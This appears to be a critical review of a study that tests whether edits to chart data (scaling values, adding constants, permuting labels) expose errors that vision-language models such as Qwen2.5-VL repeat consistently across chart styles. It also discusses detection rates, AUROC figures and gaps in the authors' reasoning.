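Khanbayov and Kurban generated charts of six types and tested three open models on them. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 900 charts, each redrawn in eight other styles. The model's answers agreed strongly across styles on 623 charts, but 97 of these answers were wrong. Based on the accuracies they report, these consistent errors made up more than a third of the model's mistakes.

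They then edited the data of those 97 charts, using only the edits that suited each question.

| Edit | Consistent errors exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest value | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

Changing the axis range exposed 13 errors, although by the theory it should have exposed none, because it does not change the right answer. Presumably some misreadings depended on how the program drew the chart.

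Together, the data edits detected 54% of the consistent errors at a threshold that also flagged 14% of right answers. Token probabilities detected 26% at the same false-alarm rate. Agreement across styles detected none by definition, because Khanbayov and Kurban selected the 97 errors for their high agreement. They also tested a method that rewords the question and restyles the chart, which detected none of ten such errors. They take this as confirmation of the theory, but a method that detects a quarter of such errors would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

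Over all 900 charts, the AUROC was 0.79 for agreement across styles, 0.88 for the data edits and 0.91 for both together. Khanbayov and Kurban write at one point that agreement across styles has the better AUROC, which contradicts their results table. The data edits needed at most four answers per chart, while agreement across styles needed nine.

The average combines very different results for different chart types. The edits exposed all 37 consistent errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, where the model may have been confusing one label with another. A firm whose reports contain mostly grouped bar charts would gain almost nothing from these edits.

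To check the theory on errors not selected for consistency, Khanbayov and Kurban classified 200 wrong answers by hand. They put 151 in the numerical class covered by the proof and 49 in the class of confused labels. The edits detected 92% of the numerical errors and 30% of the label errors. These detection rates are useful, but the classification is weaker support for the proof, because any single wrong number equals the right one plus some constant. A stronger test would check whether the model makes the same error on the edited chart.

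A small trial also used 218 real charts from ChartQA. Another model extracted the data, and a program redrew each chart twice, once with the original values and once with doubled values. GPT-4o's two answers were inconsistent on 47.5% of the charts, and Claude Sonnet 4's on 22.0%. GPT-4o was wrong on only 38.7%, so the consistency check must have flagged some correct answers too.

### Checks that reduce the blind spot

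For numerical answers, the best-supported extra check is to multiply the data and add a constant to it in separate edits. Combining the two in one chart requires one fewer question but can hide errors. Suppose a model reads a bar of height $a$ as $1.5a + 10$, so that it reads 40 as 70. If the tester doubles the data and adds 20 in a single edit, the bar's true height is 100 and the model reads 160. The answer expected from its first reading is $2 \times 70 + 20$, which is also 160, so the error goes undetected. Either edit alone would have exposed it.

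Labels need a different edit. If a model always mistakes A for B and B for A, swapping those two labels doesn't expose the error, for the same reason that reversing the question fails with left and right. Moving every label one place along does. When the right answer is A, the model says B, so the tester expects C after the move. But the right answer is now B, so the model says A, which doesn't match the expected C.

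With six labels, there are 720 ways to match the model's labels to the true ones. Swapping two labels leaves 48 of these indistinguishable from a correct reading, while moving all six along leaves only 6 (both counts include the correct reading itself). The two edits do equally well with four labels, and the swap does better with three. On 150 charts with six labels, the swap flagged 8 and the move flagged 66. Khanbayov and Kurban describe this eightfold gain as a match for the theory, because 48 is eight times 6. But the theory's eightfold ratio is between the errors that each edit could miss, while the measured one is between the errors caught. If all 720 matchings were equally likely, the edits would catch 93% and 99%. The gain is large, but the theory doesn't predict its size, which depends on the mistakes the model makes.

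The same dependence explains an apparent conflict with earlier results on classifiers. Khanbayov and Kurban cite 2011 tests of classifier software in which permuting the class labels exposed the most faults and numerical changes exposed among the fewest. Their own result was the reverse. A set of edits that works well on an image classifier may therefore miss most of the errors of a model that reads numbers from charts.

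These edits require the data behind the picture, so they cannot be applied directly to photographs. For photographs, the simplest protection is to check by hand a random sample of the answers that passed every test, which can reveal errors that no alteration would expose. If 16% of consistent answers are wrong, as they were for Qwen2.5-VL on the generated charts, a sample of 20 has about a 97% chance of containing at least one error.
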